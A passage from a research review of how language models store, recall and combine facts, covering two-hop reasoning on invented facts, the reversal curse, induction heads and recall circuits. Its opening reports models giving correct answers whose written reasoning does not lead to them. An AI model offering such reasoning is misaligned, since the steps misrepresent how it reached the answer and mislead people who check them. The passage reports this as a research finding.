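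Automatic checks that compare each step with the evidence miss most of these failures. Chu and colleagues tested three such programs, each set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the sound responses, and the best caught 11% of the 145 cases. A separate program that checked whether the steps led to the stated answer caught 42.8%.

The study also found 28 correct answers whose written steps did not address the question or did not lead to the answer. The models must have reached these answers in a way the steps don't show, such as recalling a fact from training or guessing from the names in the passages. A correct answer with a chain of thought can therefore come from memory or a shortcut. Readers can rule this out only by checking that the steps lead to the answer and that the answer changes when the facts change.

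## Models trained on invented facts

Nobody outside the developer can search all the text a language model was trained on, so outsiders can't be sure whether it memorised or inferred a correct answer about real people or places. Inventing the facts removes most of this doubt. If an invented company, Tavrin Ferries, exists only in a researcher's data, the researcher knows every sentence about it that the model was trained on, how often each appeared and which appeared together. The model can't have memorised a fact that follows from the data but is never stated in it. The researcher can also change how the model learns each fact and measure how this affects what it can infer.

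### Two facts in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 chains of two facts for *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question joining the two facts is in which city Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 chains, the training data included the single facts and the joined question, answered both directly and step by step, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the joined questions for the test. They wrote each item in 30 wordings and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

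The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could join them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to join them immediately, they did no better than guessing. They had not even partly learned to do this, since the two open models gave the correct answers nearly the same probability throughout training as answers shuffled among the questions. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the two-hop curse.

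### When models did join the facts

Llama 3 8B began to answer some joined questions immediately when both facts of a chain were always in the same training document. Placing a few details about the same couple between the two facts had little effect on accuracy. Placing facts about three other couples there lowered it, and facts about ten reduced it to chance.

Balesni and colleagues count this as two-hop reasoning, but they point out that the model can now learn a direct association between Russ and Showing because the two names occur together. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude this shortcut, so the success is weak evidence of inference. The model also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the right chain and ten others, which agrees with the ImplicitHop results.

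The most convincing success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. The model may already have known that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 small datasets of this kind, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts without writing out intermediate steps, which is roughly a third of those for which it knew both facts.

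No text connects the invented Nadia to Odersky, so the model can't have memorised that answer. It might have guessed a few other answers from people's names. In another of the paper's examples, Nadia was born in Finland, and her surname, Virtanen, is common there. But the model couldn't infer her favourite programming language from her surname.

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. In preliminary tests, they ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases.

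### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to use a single fact if the question reverses it. Suppose a model learns the sentence "Arno Vell is the father of Pim Lund". It may correctly complete "Arno Vell is the father of" but fail to answer "Who is Pim Lund's father?" Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023.

The model may not have learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations, or it may be able to recall the names only in the order in which it learned them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations with four kinds of question:

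| Question | Answer | Order of names | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arno Vell is the father of whom? | Pim Lund | as in training | as in training |
| Who is the son of Arno Vell? | Pim Lund | as in training | inverse |
| Who is the father of Pim Lund? | Arno Vell | reversed | as in training |
| Pim Lund is the son of whom? | Arno Vell | reversed | inverse |

One study trained small models from scratch on text about invented people. The text stated most relationships in both directions, but for 500 small groups of people it stated them in only one. The models did far better on questions that kept the names in the same order as the training text, and whether a question used the original relation or its inverse made little difference. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although reversing them requires no new word.

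The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). It was also absent in recall tests on a diffusion language model, which does not have to produce text from left to right. Word order therefore explains the gap better than a failure to learn what "father" and "son" mean, at least for small models trained from scratch.

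### The rule without the facts

The training text never says that Pim is Arno's son, but a model could answer the second question in the table without inferring this, by recalling the name that followed Arno's. Zhu and colleagues therefore included a test with new people, whose relationship the model sees only in the prompt. For example, it might have to complete "Arno Vell is the father of Pim Lund. Pim Lund is the son of".

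With 2,000 groups of people in the main training text, a model correctly answered over 95% of questions about unstated facts for people in its training data, but almost none for new people, so it had evidently not learned a general rule. Zhu and colleagues suggest that below a certain amount of data, models rely on which names occur together. Inventing the facts therefore does not rule out memorised associations, and the test with new names is also needed.

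With more training data, the pattern reversed. At 10,000 groups, the model completed 95% of the inverse relations and 97% of the symmetric ones correctly for new people. At 200,000, it correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions about unstated facts concerning people in its training text. It could apply the rule to a fact in the prompt but no longer remembered the facts from training, probably because the network was too small to store so many names. Adding layers greatly improved its score. A model needs both the rule and the facts to infer something from memory, so inference sometimes depends on memorisation.

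Varied wording also raised accuracy on inverse relations for new people. With 10,000 groups, accuracy was 13.5% when the text described each group in one wording and 95% when it used ten.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that when the prompt in the test with new people contains only two names, a model can succeed by copying the one that is not in the question. The sudden improvement may therefore partly reflect learning to copy unfamiliar names. The problem is more serious for their grandfather test, in which A is the father of B and B is the father of C. Accuracy rose from near zero with 50,000 training groups to 47.6% with 100,000, but a model that picked at random between the two other names in the prompt would be right half the time.

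### Long training and more hops

Small models can learn to join two facts if they train for long enough. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues described this as grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later answers new questions correctly. According to Balesni and colleagues' summary of that work, training took 50 passes through the data, and the result depended on the ratio of joined facts to single facts. A model can memorise a few joined facts one by one, but as their number grows, a general way of joining them becomes more efficient. Even then, the ability did not extend to examples unlike those in training.

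The ratio of joined facts to single facts could partly explain the chance-level scores for Russ and Hay. In that experiment, each bridge entity in the practice chains occurred in two single facts and only one joined fact. Balesni and colleagues concede that this may have done too little to make the models learn a general method. They add that nobody knows whether ordinary pre-training text has a better ratio.

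Memorisation does not always come first. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on new people rose abruptly after about 20 passes, before the model did well on questions that depended on memorised people.

Karmim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which the amount of training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops in a chain. If two hops took 10,000 examples and each extra hop multiplied the requirement by ten, four hops would take a million. This may be one reason why accuracy fell so steeply with chain length in the tests of real facts recalled from memory.

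### Rote learning before inference

If models need stored facts to infer from memory, more thorough memorisation might help. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* by training models in two phases. The models first memorised pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless symbol, then learned from ordinary questions what the symbol meant, for example "is the mother of".

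In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B memorised 100 facts about authors and then practised on 50 of them with a single question wording. The researchers then tested it with ten other wordings. The model answered 35% of the questions correctly after three passes through the facts in the memorisation phase, 89% after six and 98% after ten. More rote learning made the facts easier to recall in new wordings, but recalling a memorised fact in a new wording is not inference.

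For a test of inference, the model first memorised who was whose mother. It then trained on these facts together with separate facts about where the children had studied. The question was where a given mother's child had studied:

| Passes of rote learning | Correct in free answers | Correct among 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
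| 20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper memorisation improves reasoning. The free-answer score rose sharply, from 0.14 to 0.36, but only between 15 and 20 passes, and the multiple-choice score did not change then. The marking was also lenient. A response of up to 50 tokens counted as correct if it contained the right school, so the model could have named several schools or written out the child's name first. The result also comes from one small model and one pair of relations, and the model with 20 passes had trained for longer. The result is worth following up, but it is far weaker evidence than the recall results. With both facts in the prompt, the model scored 0.95.

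The two-phase method also helped with reversed facts. After training on reversed questions about half of the mothers, the model correctly answered 26% of the reversed questions about the other half. The score was 1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 100% with the original fact in the prompt.

### People who never occur in a joined fact

Karmim and colleagues found in an experiment published in June 2026 that thorough memorisation was not enough for extrapolation. They trained GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy.

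The researchers divided the people into two groups, with no friendships or enmities between them. The training text for the first group also contained joined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For the second group, it contained only single facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on everyone else. These are some of the results:

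| Text added for the first group | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group | Single-fact accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Sentences that omit the friend's name | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Triples that omit the friend's name | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

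Nothing the researchers added helped with the second group. In some conditions the model had forgotten many single facts about these people, but forgetting can't explain the whole failure. A model with a more modern design, similar to Llama 3, recalled 99% of the single facts in one condition and still answered only 1% of the joined questions.

Even the 0.76 for the first group may not reflect inference. A sentence such as "Ilan Brock's friend was born in 1987" states the joined fact without naming the friend. If the pre-training text contained the facts used in the test, the model could have memorised them. That would fit with the findings that sentences naming the friend did not help on their own and that three-hop accuracy never exceeded 0.02. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way to join facts.

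They conclude that a model must see people in joined facts during pre-training before it can join facts about them. As a general claim, this conflicts with the Scala experiment, where Llama 3 8B had never seen Nadia in a joined fact. Both results could hold if the requirement applies mainly to the bridge entity. Scala is real, so the model had probably seen it in many contexts, including joined facts. In Karmim and colleagues' second group, the friend was as new to joined facts as the person in the question. This explanation would also fit Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that success depends on how a model learned the second fact.

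### New facts built on old categories

Models can build on some of their existing knowledge much more easily than on the rest. Mehri and Schütze (October 2026) investigated why in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They made new relations by relabelling known ones. For example, they replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They taught a model that the emblem of Paris in a fictional novel is a crab, without mentioning continents, and then asked for Munich's emblem, which was not in the training data. The model therefore had to rely on what Munich had in common with Paris.

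The researchers did this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured each relation's recall, or how often the model gave the correct original answer, such as Europe for Paris. They also measured its linear readability. For this, they trained a simple classifier to predict the continent from a weighted sum of numbers in the model's internal state, then tested it on places outside its training data.

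Linear readability predicted how well the new relation would generalise better than recall did. Its correlation with accuracy on the held-out places was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. Holding recall constant lowered the correlation for readability only to 0.79 to 0.86, while holding readability constant lowered the correlation for recall to between 0.40 and 0.58. A model may therefore state a fact reliably without being able to generalise from it. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support such generalisation active and the others inert.

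Part of this correlation is expected, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model have similar tasks. Both learn from some places and then classify others, so a category whose members resemble each other is easier for both. The study did not test whether changing a relation's readability would change generalisation. Some answers may also come from place names, because a few of the relations concern a town's region or official language, which the town's name can suggest.

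### Rewriting facts so that models can join them

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) changed how a model stores a fact. Shi's example is a woman called Lena Hart who becomes a citizen of Japan. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model can name her new country, but when asked for its head of state, it may name the head of state of her old country. Shi argues that the model has learned to produce the word "Japan" but does not treat the phrase "Lena Hart's country" as a reference to Japan when it looks up the head of state.

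The proposed method, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty to the training objective:

```
penalty = distance² between the states for "Lena Hart's country" and "Japan"
          / length² of the state for "Japan"
```

Each state is a list of numbers that the model computes as it processes the words, and the penalty is zero when the two lists are the same. A second penalty keeps the states for other people's countries from changing. The training data contains no joined questions.

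Shi tested the method on Balesni and colleagues' questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. The scores are for answers without written steps:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Best earlier penalty, from Balesni and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Second fact asked directly | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The last row is the practical limit, since a model that doesn't know who created Scala can't answer the joined question. With LEGIBLE, Llama-3-8B reached almost three quarters of that limit.

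The method also worked on 213 questions in which Shi replaced a real fact with a false one. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.71, higher than the 0.54 the model scored on the same chains with the original facts. Training on extra reasoning examples written by another language model gave only 0.27, so a lack of reasoning practice does not seem to have been the main problem.

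The model memorises the new fact with either method, but one way of storing it makes it much more useful for inference, so it is hard to treat memorisation and inference as opposites. The evidence covers only bridge entities the model already knew, such as Japan, not chains of two invented facts like that of Russ and Hay. The extra penalty also supplies a link that ordinary training may never produce.

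### From small worlds to large models

A success with invented facts is easier to generalise from than a failure. If Llama 3 8B can combine a new fact about Nadia with an old one about Scala, then language models can infer without written steps, and larger ones can presumably do so too. A failure may have more to do with the experiment, since the models may have been too small, the sentences too uniform, or the brief fine-tuning too different from pre-training, in which the same person or place appears in many contexts.

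Exact thresholds are especially unlikely to carry over to other models. Zhu and colleagues' models trained from scratch needed at most 10,000 groups of people to learn inverse relations, but a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text reached only 38% accuracy with 30,000 groups and 99% with 50,000. Accuracy rose suddenly in both cases, but at different numbers of groups, even though these were all small models of the same type.

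Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would fail in the same way, because extra parameters cannot replace missing training examples. However, their largest model had 774 million parameters, and they leave open whether related facts that occur together in natural text could replace their joined facts. Greenblatt's results for commercial models on largely unrelated real facts suggest that large models do not need to have seen each particular combination in training, though they may still need to have seen the bridge entity in other combinations.

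He, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked at a scale closer to that of real knowledge in *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*. They trained T5 and Llama 2 models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, then tested them on facts that were missing from the data but followed from it. For example, a book's language can be inferred from its author and the language the author writes in. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 82% when recalling a sample of the training facts.

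Training on the facts improved the models' answers to 1,200 joined questions, but after a certain point memorising more facts did not help further. The models hardly improved on 1,050 reversed questions, although they became steadily better at recalling the original facts. The limits found with invented people therefore also appear with millions of real facts, at least in these older models. But all of these models had been trained on ordinary text before the experiment, and that text may have contained some of the facts missing from Wikidata.

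## Mechanisms inside the model

Experiments with invented facts control what a model can learn but don't show how it computes an answer. To study that, researchers measure and change the numbers inside the network. Their explanations are hypotheses, and the best evidence for them comes from interventions. If a component does a particular job, disabling it should disrupt that job more than disabling a similar component chosen at random.

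A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its state, and updates these states in a series of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's state separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state in the final layer, so to complete "The capital of France is", it must move information about France into the state of "is".

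### Copying by matching a pattern

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the pair makes B more likely. The ferry prompt illustrates how this works if each name or relation counts as one token and the dates and punctuation are left out:

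```
Tavrin Ferries   meets in   Osmere
Tavrin Ferries   meets in   Tavrin
Tavrin Ferries   meets in   Tavrin
Tavrin Ferries   meets in
```

In an early layer, a previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's state. The states for "Osmere" and both occurrences of "Tavrin" then record that "meets in" came before them. In a later layer, an induction head compares the last token, "meets in", with these records. It attends to the three matching town tokens and raises the scores of those towns. If it attends to all three equally, Tavrin's score rises more because Tavrin occurs twice.

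This procedure works for any tokens, including the index numbers that Lee and colleagues used in place of names. It can solve a historical query if the answer has already followed the same relation, but it cannot produce a name that is absent from the prompt. It also misses historical queries whose answer appears in the prompt but never after that relation. For example, if Kelland appears only in the fact that Kelland licenses Tavrin Ferries, exact matching does not select Kelland for a "meets in" query.

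Looser copying could still do so. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found attention heads that promote words from the prompt even without a matching pattern, a behaviour they call parroting. Removing the earlier match from their prompts weakened copying but did not eliminate it.

Other researchers have tested the two steps by disabling attention heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled eight or nine previous-token heads in two models with one billion parameters. This cut the models' accuracy at continuing repeated patterns from 4% and 1% to zero, while disabling random heads did not lower it. The evidence is weak because accuracy was so low at the start. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a stronger test of the second step. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion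 parameters predicted repeated sequences no better than chance. A three-billion-parameter model did much worse without them than with them, but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

Copying depends on more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in a model with 70 million parameters, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Larger models also spread copying over many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only four in models with a built-in copying module.

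Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also complete patterns that are similar but not identical to earlier ones, and may account for most of what models learn from a prompt. They say their evidence for this broader claim is mainly correlational in large models.

### Recalling a stored fact

When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it cannot copy the answer from the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) propose that the model recalls the answer in three steps. First, early MLPs add information about Beats Music to the state of the subject's last token. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the owner from the subject's state.

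To see what a state contains, the researchers converted it into a list of likely words, as the model does in its final layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". From the middle layers onwards, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The average of the subject's token vectors before the first layer gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The researchers cancelled the updates from each kind of component in turn and found that the early MLPs supplied most of the added information.

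The researchers then blocked the last token's attention to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. This supports the proposed order, in which information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

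It is less clear which component stores the fact. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on random facts and found that the subject's initial vector already contained its attributes, and the MLP only selected the one that matched the relation. When they replaced the subject vectors with new ones for a different set of facts, the unchanged MLP retrieved the new facts correctly, so it could not have been storing the old ones. Real names often span several tokens, and the researchers suggest that in large models a vector containing the subject's attributes may form in the middle layers instead. In both accounts, the subject's hidden state would then contain its attributes, but the accounts differ on how the attributes get there and whether MLPs or attention heads select among them.

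How well a model recalls a fact depends strongly on how often the fact occurs in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall for the model OLMo, after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. This correlation doesn't show whether the model has stored the relation or only an association between two names. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* points out that a model ignores the relation if it relies on how often subject and answer occur together. Such a model may call Toronto the capital of Canada because the two names often appear together.

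Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught several models 20 pairs of invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One version of the training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other kept the subject and answer in separate statements, for example by stating that Copperton is coloured green, that two other cities are red and blue, and that the capital of Andoria is coloured green.

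After training on direct statements, the models gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned which words belong together but made little use of the rest of the sentence. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
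| Direct statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect statements | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

Simple questions did not distinguish the two kinds of learning. To locate the difference, the researchers reset some layers to their values before fine-tuning. After training on direct statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice accuracy always depended on the lowest third. They conclude that the network stores word associations and usable facts in largely separate places. Learning from the indirect text also requires connecting two statements, so part of the improvement on two-hop questions could come from practice at combining them.

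### Why two known facts may not combine

Models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens because models identify the bridge entity, which links the two facts, too late. Suppose a model is asked for the home town of the chair of Tavrin Ferries. If it identifies the chair as Mira Doss in layer 12, but her home town is stored in layers 5 to 10, the computation has already passed the layers needed to retrieve the town.

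The researchers tested this with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer". To find out what a state represented, they used a method called Patchscopes, inserting the state into a prompt that asks for descriptions of named things and checking which name the model wrote.

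Across six models, researchers could read the bridge, the intermediate entity that links the two facts in a question, from the last word of the song title in 41 to 78% of cases, usually in an early layer. The answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not. The bridge also appeared later in failed cases in three other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two, so its late appearance alone does not explain the errors.

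Biran and colleagues then tried back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one so that the model processes it again. This corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, counting a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, and a user would not know in advance which one to choose. The result is still good evidence that the network often contained what it needed but did not use it at the right point.

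Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, published in January, question whether models follow the hops in order. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops and recorded the average layer at which each entity could first be read:

| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
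| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The answer appeared before the first bridge entity in Llama 3 on four-hop questions, and before the second in both models on three-hop questions. Neither result could occur if the models looked up the facts strictly in order. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and that later attention heads select among them. In this account, a model fails if it recalls the later facts too weakly or does not select the right entity.

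However, the early answer may be a guess that contributes little to the final output. To test its influence, the researchers replaced individual states with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, changing the early states at the end of the question had a larger effect than changing those at the subject. In Llama 3 it had a much smaller effect, even though Llama 3 is the model in which the answer appeared before the first bridge. The study also kept any question for which the model correctly answered each individual fact and the full question. This selection does not exclude direct associations between subject and answer, which could make an answer readable early without any inference.

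A third explanation concerns training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented symbols. The training data also included joined facts built from 95% of these facts, while the other 5% occurred only as single facts. The model eventually learned to answer new joined questions if the second fact came from the 95%, even if the first did not, but it almost never succeeded if the second fact came from the 5%.

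By layer 5, the model had formed a state for the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, and its difficulty with joined questions lay in the layers above. The researchers could replace this state with one for the same entity from another fact. The more often the answer stayed the same after this replacement, the better the model did on new questions. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. For a joined question, the upper layers must start from the bridge and look up the second fact, which they have not been trained to do.

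A linear formula could predict the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for joined ones, as one would expect if the upper layers do little more than convert the format of a single fact. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as internal states instead of words, and accuracy on the joined questions improved considerably. They also built a looped version in which the same four layers process the text twice. It answered 97% of the joined questions correctly when only the second fact had been learned by itself, and 84% when both facts had. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

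In all three accounts, the bridge in two-hop questions usually becomes readable before the answer. The accounts differ on longer chains and on why two-hop questions fail. Finding the bridge earlier should help if the model fails because it finds the bridge too late, but if the cause is training, it won't help unless the upper layers have learned to use the second fact. The August study supports the training explanation, because the network and its depth were the same for every question and only the training history of the second fact differed. But the network was tiny, and nobody has run the equivalent comparison in a large pre-trained model.

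Back-patching and looping both send the bridge through the early layers again, which would help under either explanation, so they cannot be used to distinguish between the two. They are consistent with Subramani's suggestion that a looped design helps GPT-6 Astra follow longer chains.

A network may also be limited in how much it can combine in one pass. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a Transformer answering without writing out intermediate steps needs either MLPs wide enough to hold a table of all the facts, or initial vectors that grow exponentially with the number of hops. With ten relations, each subject has 100 possible two-hop questions and 10,000 four-hop questions. Writing out the steps removes this requirement.

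### When prompt and memory compete

A prompt can contain a statement that contradicts a fact the model has stored. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. A model outputs London if it copies from the prompt, or Warsaw if it recalls the stored fact.

Larger models generally gave the stored answer more often, but this depended on the model family and the type of fact. Averaged over all models, they gave the stored answer to 58% of questions about official languages and only 7% of questions about company founders. Some smaller models had never learned who founded the companies, so their low scores do not show that the prompt overrode a stored answer.

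When contradicted, 17 of the 31 models gave the stored answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect, perhaps because they had trained on so much text that they had learned even the rarer facts well. The prompt's wording mattered more than any of these factors. In Qwen3-14B, changing how the prompt asked for the capital shifted the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. A test with one wording therefore cannot establish whether a model generally copies or recalls.

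The researchers also converted each layer's states into likely words. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which suggests the model resolves the conflict late. They did not intervene on those layers, so this part of the evidence is observational.

Irrelevant text can also interfere with recall, even if it offers no rival answer. Kukreja and colleagues measured how a sentence placed before "The capital of Germany is" changed the score of "Berlin":

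| Sentence before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a drop of 1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third. Yet the information about Germany was still intact in the subject's state. The researchers traced part of the loss to a small group of attention heads, which attended more to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the correct answer. These heads also raised the scores of words such as "Computers", but the main damage came from their drawing less from the question.

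Preventing about ten of these heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and mostly preserved the benefit of useful text. Replacing the last token's state with one from a run without the irrelevant sentence recovered 97.6%, so almost all of the accuracy loss passes through that state. However, this replacement requires first running the model without the irrelevant sentence.

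In the forecasting experiments, multi-hop retrieval can therefore hurt predictions, because some of the facts it adds are irrelevant to the query.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training strongly favours learning to copy first. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, where the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A rule that improves many predictions lowers the average more than one that improves a few.

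Suppose a model trains on 100 forecasting queries and at first gives every correct answer a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.61. Any rule that solves a query raises the correct answer's probability to 50%, which lowers the loss to 0.69. Copying solves 60 of the queries. A two-hop rule solves 10, but copying also solves 8 of those, because in each of them the company has already met in its chair's home town.

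| Rule | Queries improved | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, learned first | 60 | 2.35 |
| Two-hop rule, learned first | 10 | 0.39 |
| Two-hop rule, learned after copying | 2 | 0.08 |

If the model learned the two-hop rule first, the rule would lower the loss by a sixth as much as copying does. Once the model has learned copying, the benefit of the two-hop rule falls by 80%, to a thirtieth of copying's. The example assumes that a second rule doesn't help with queries the first already solves. In practice, the second rule might make the model more confident on those queries, so its benefit would be somewhat larger. The two-hop rule is also harder to learn, since it works only after the model has learned both facts.

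Copying is useful in ordinary text as well. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) examined 41.7 billion tokens of training text. In 31.7% of positions, the correct token had followed the same preceding token earlier in the passage, so an induction head could have predicted it. The researchers then trained a one-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with no training signal from those positions.

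After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time. A second model, whose training ignored positions where copying was rewarded, did so only 13.3% of the time. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of positions chosen at random, scored 93.5%. The second model therefore copied poorly because the reward for copying was removed, not because it had fewer positions to learn from.

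Both models also did 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as completing "Egypt" with "Cairo" after seeing other countries with their capitals. With ordinary prompts, they scored about the same, at 20.6% for the model with the usual training and 19.5% for the one trained without the reward for copying. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the usual model scored 15.1% and the other scored 22.1%, which shows that part of the usual model's success had come from repeating answers in the prompt.

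These results show that a model can learn to produce new answers without first becoming good at copying. Part of the advantage (22.1% versus 15.1%) may be artificial, because the altered training also seems to discourage the model from repeating words, which helps whenever the answer is not in the prompt. The tasks included recalling single facts but did not specifically test two-hop inference, so it is unknown whether the same change would help models combine facts.

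Training on single facts creates a similar problem inside the network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it trains the upper layers to pass on a finished answer but not to use a bridge entity. Allen-Zhu's related advice is to train on two-hop examples early, so that a model's internal states develop in a form suited to reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge.

### Correct answers with different causes

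Researchers who study recall usually start with questions a model answers correctly and assume that it has recalled the facts. Saynova and colleagues checked this assumption for 1,209 questions that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, a set that many such studies use. They found that 510 of the answers probably relied on heuristics, such as guessing a nationality from a name, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

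The researchers therefore developed PrISM, a method for building separate sets of examples for each kind of prediction. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question. The guesswork set contains unconfident answers of the right type, such as a city for a place of birth. The heuristics set contains confident answers about invented people that a name or the question's wording could explain. The exact recall set contains confident, correct answers about well-known subjects, with no sign of a heuristic. A fourth set contains ordinary sentences that do not ask for a fact.

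The researchers then applied two common methods to GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing disrupts the subject and restores one internal state at a time to find out which states bring the original prediction back. The other method blocks the last token's attention to the subject, as Geva and colleagues had done:

| Kind of prediction | States that matter most in causal tracing | Fall in probability when the subject is blocked |
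|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle layers, last token of the subject | About 80% |
| Heuristics | No single decisive position | Almost none |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last token of the prompt | About 40% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, last token of the prompt | About 7% |

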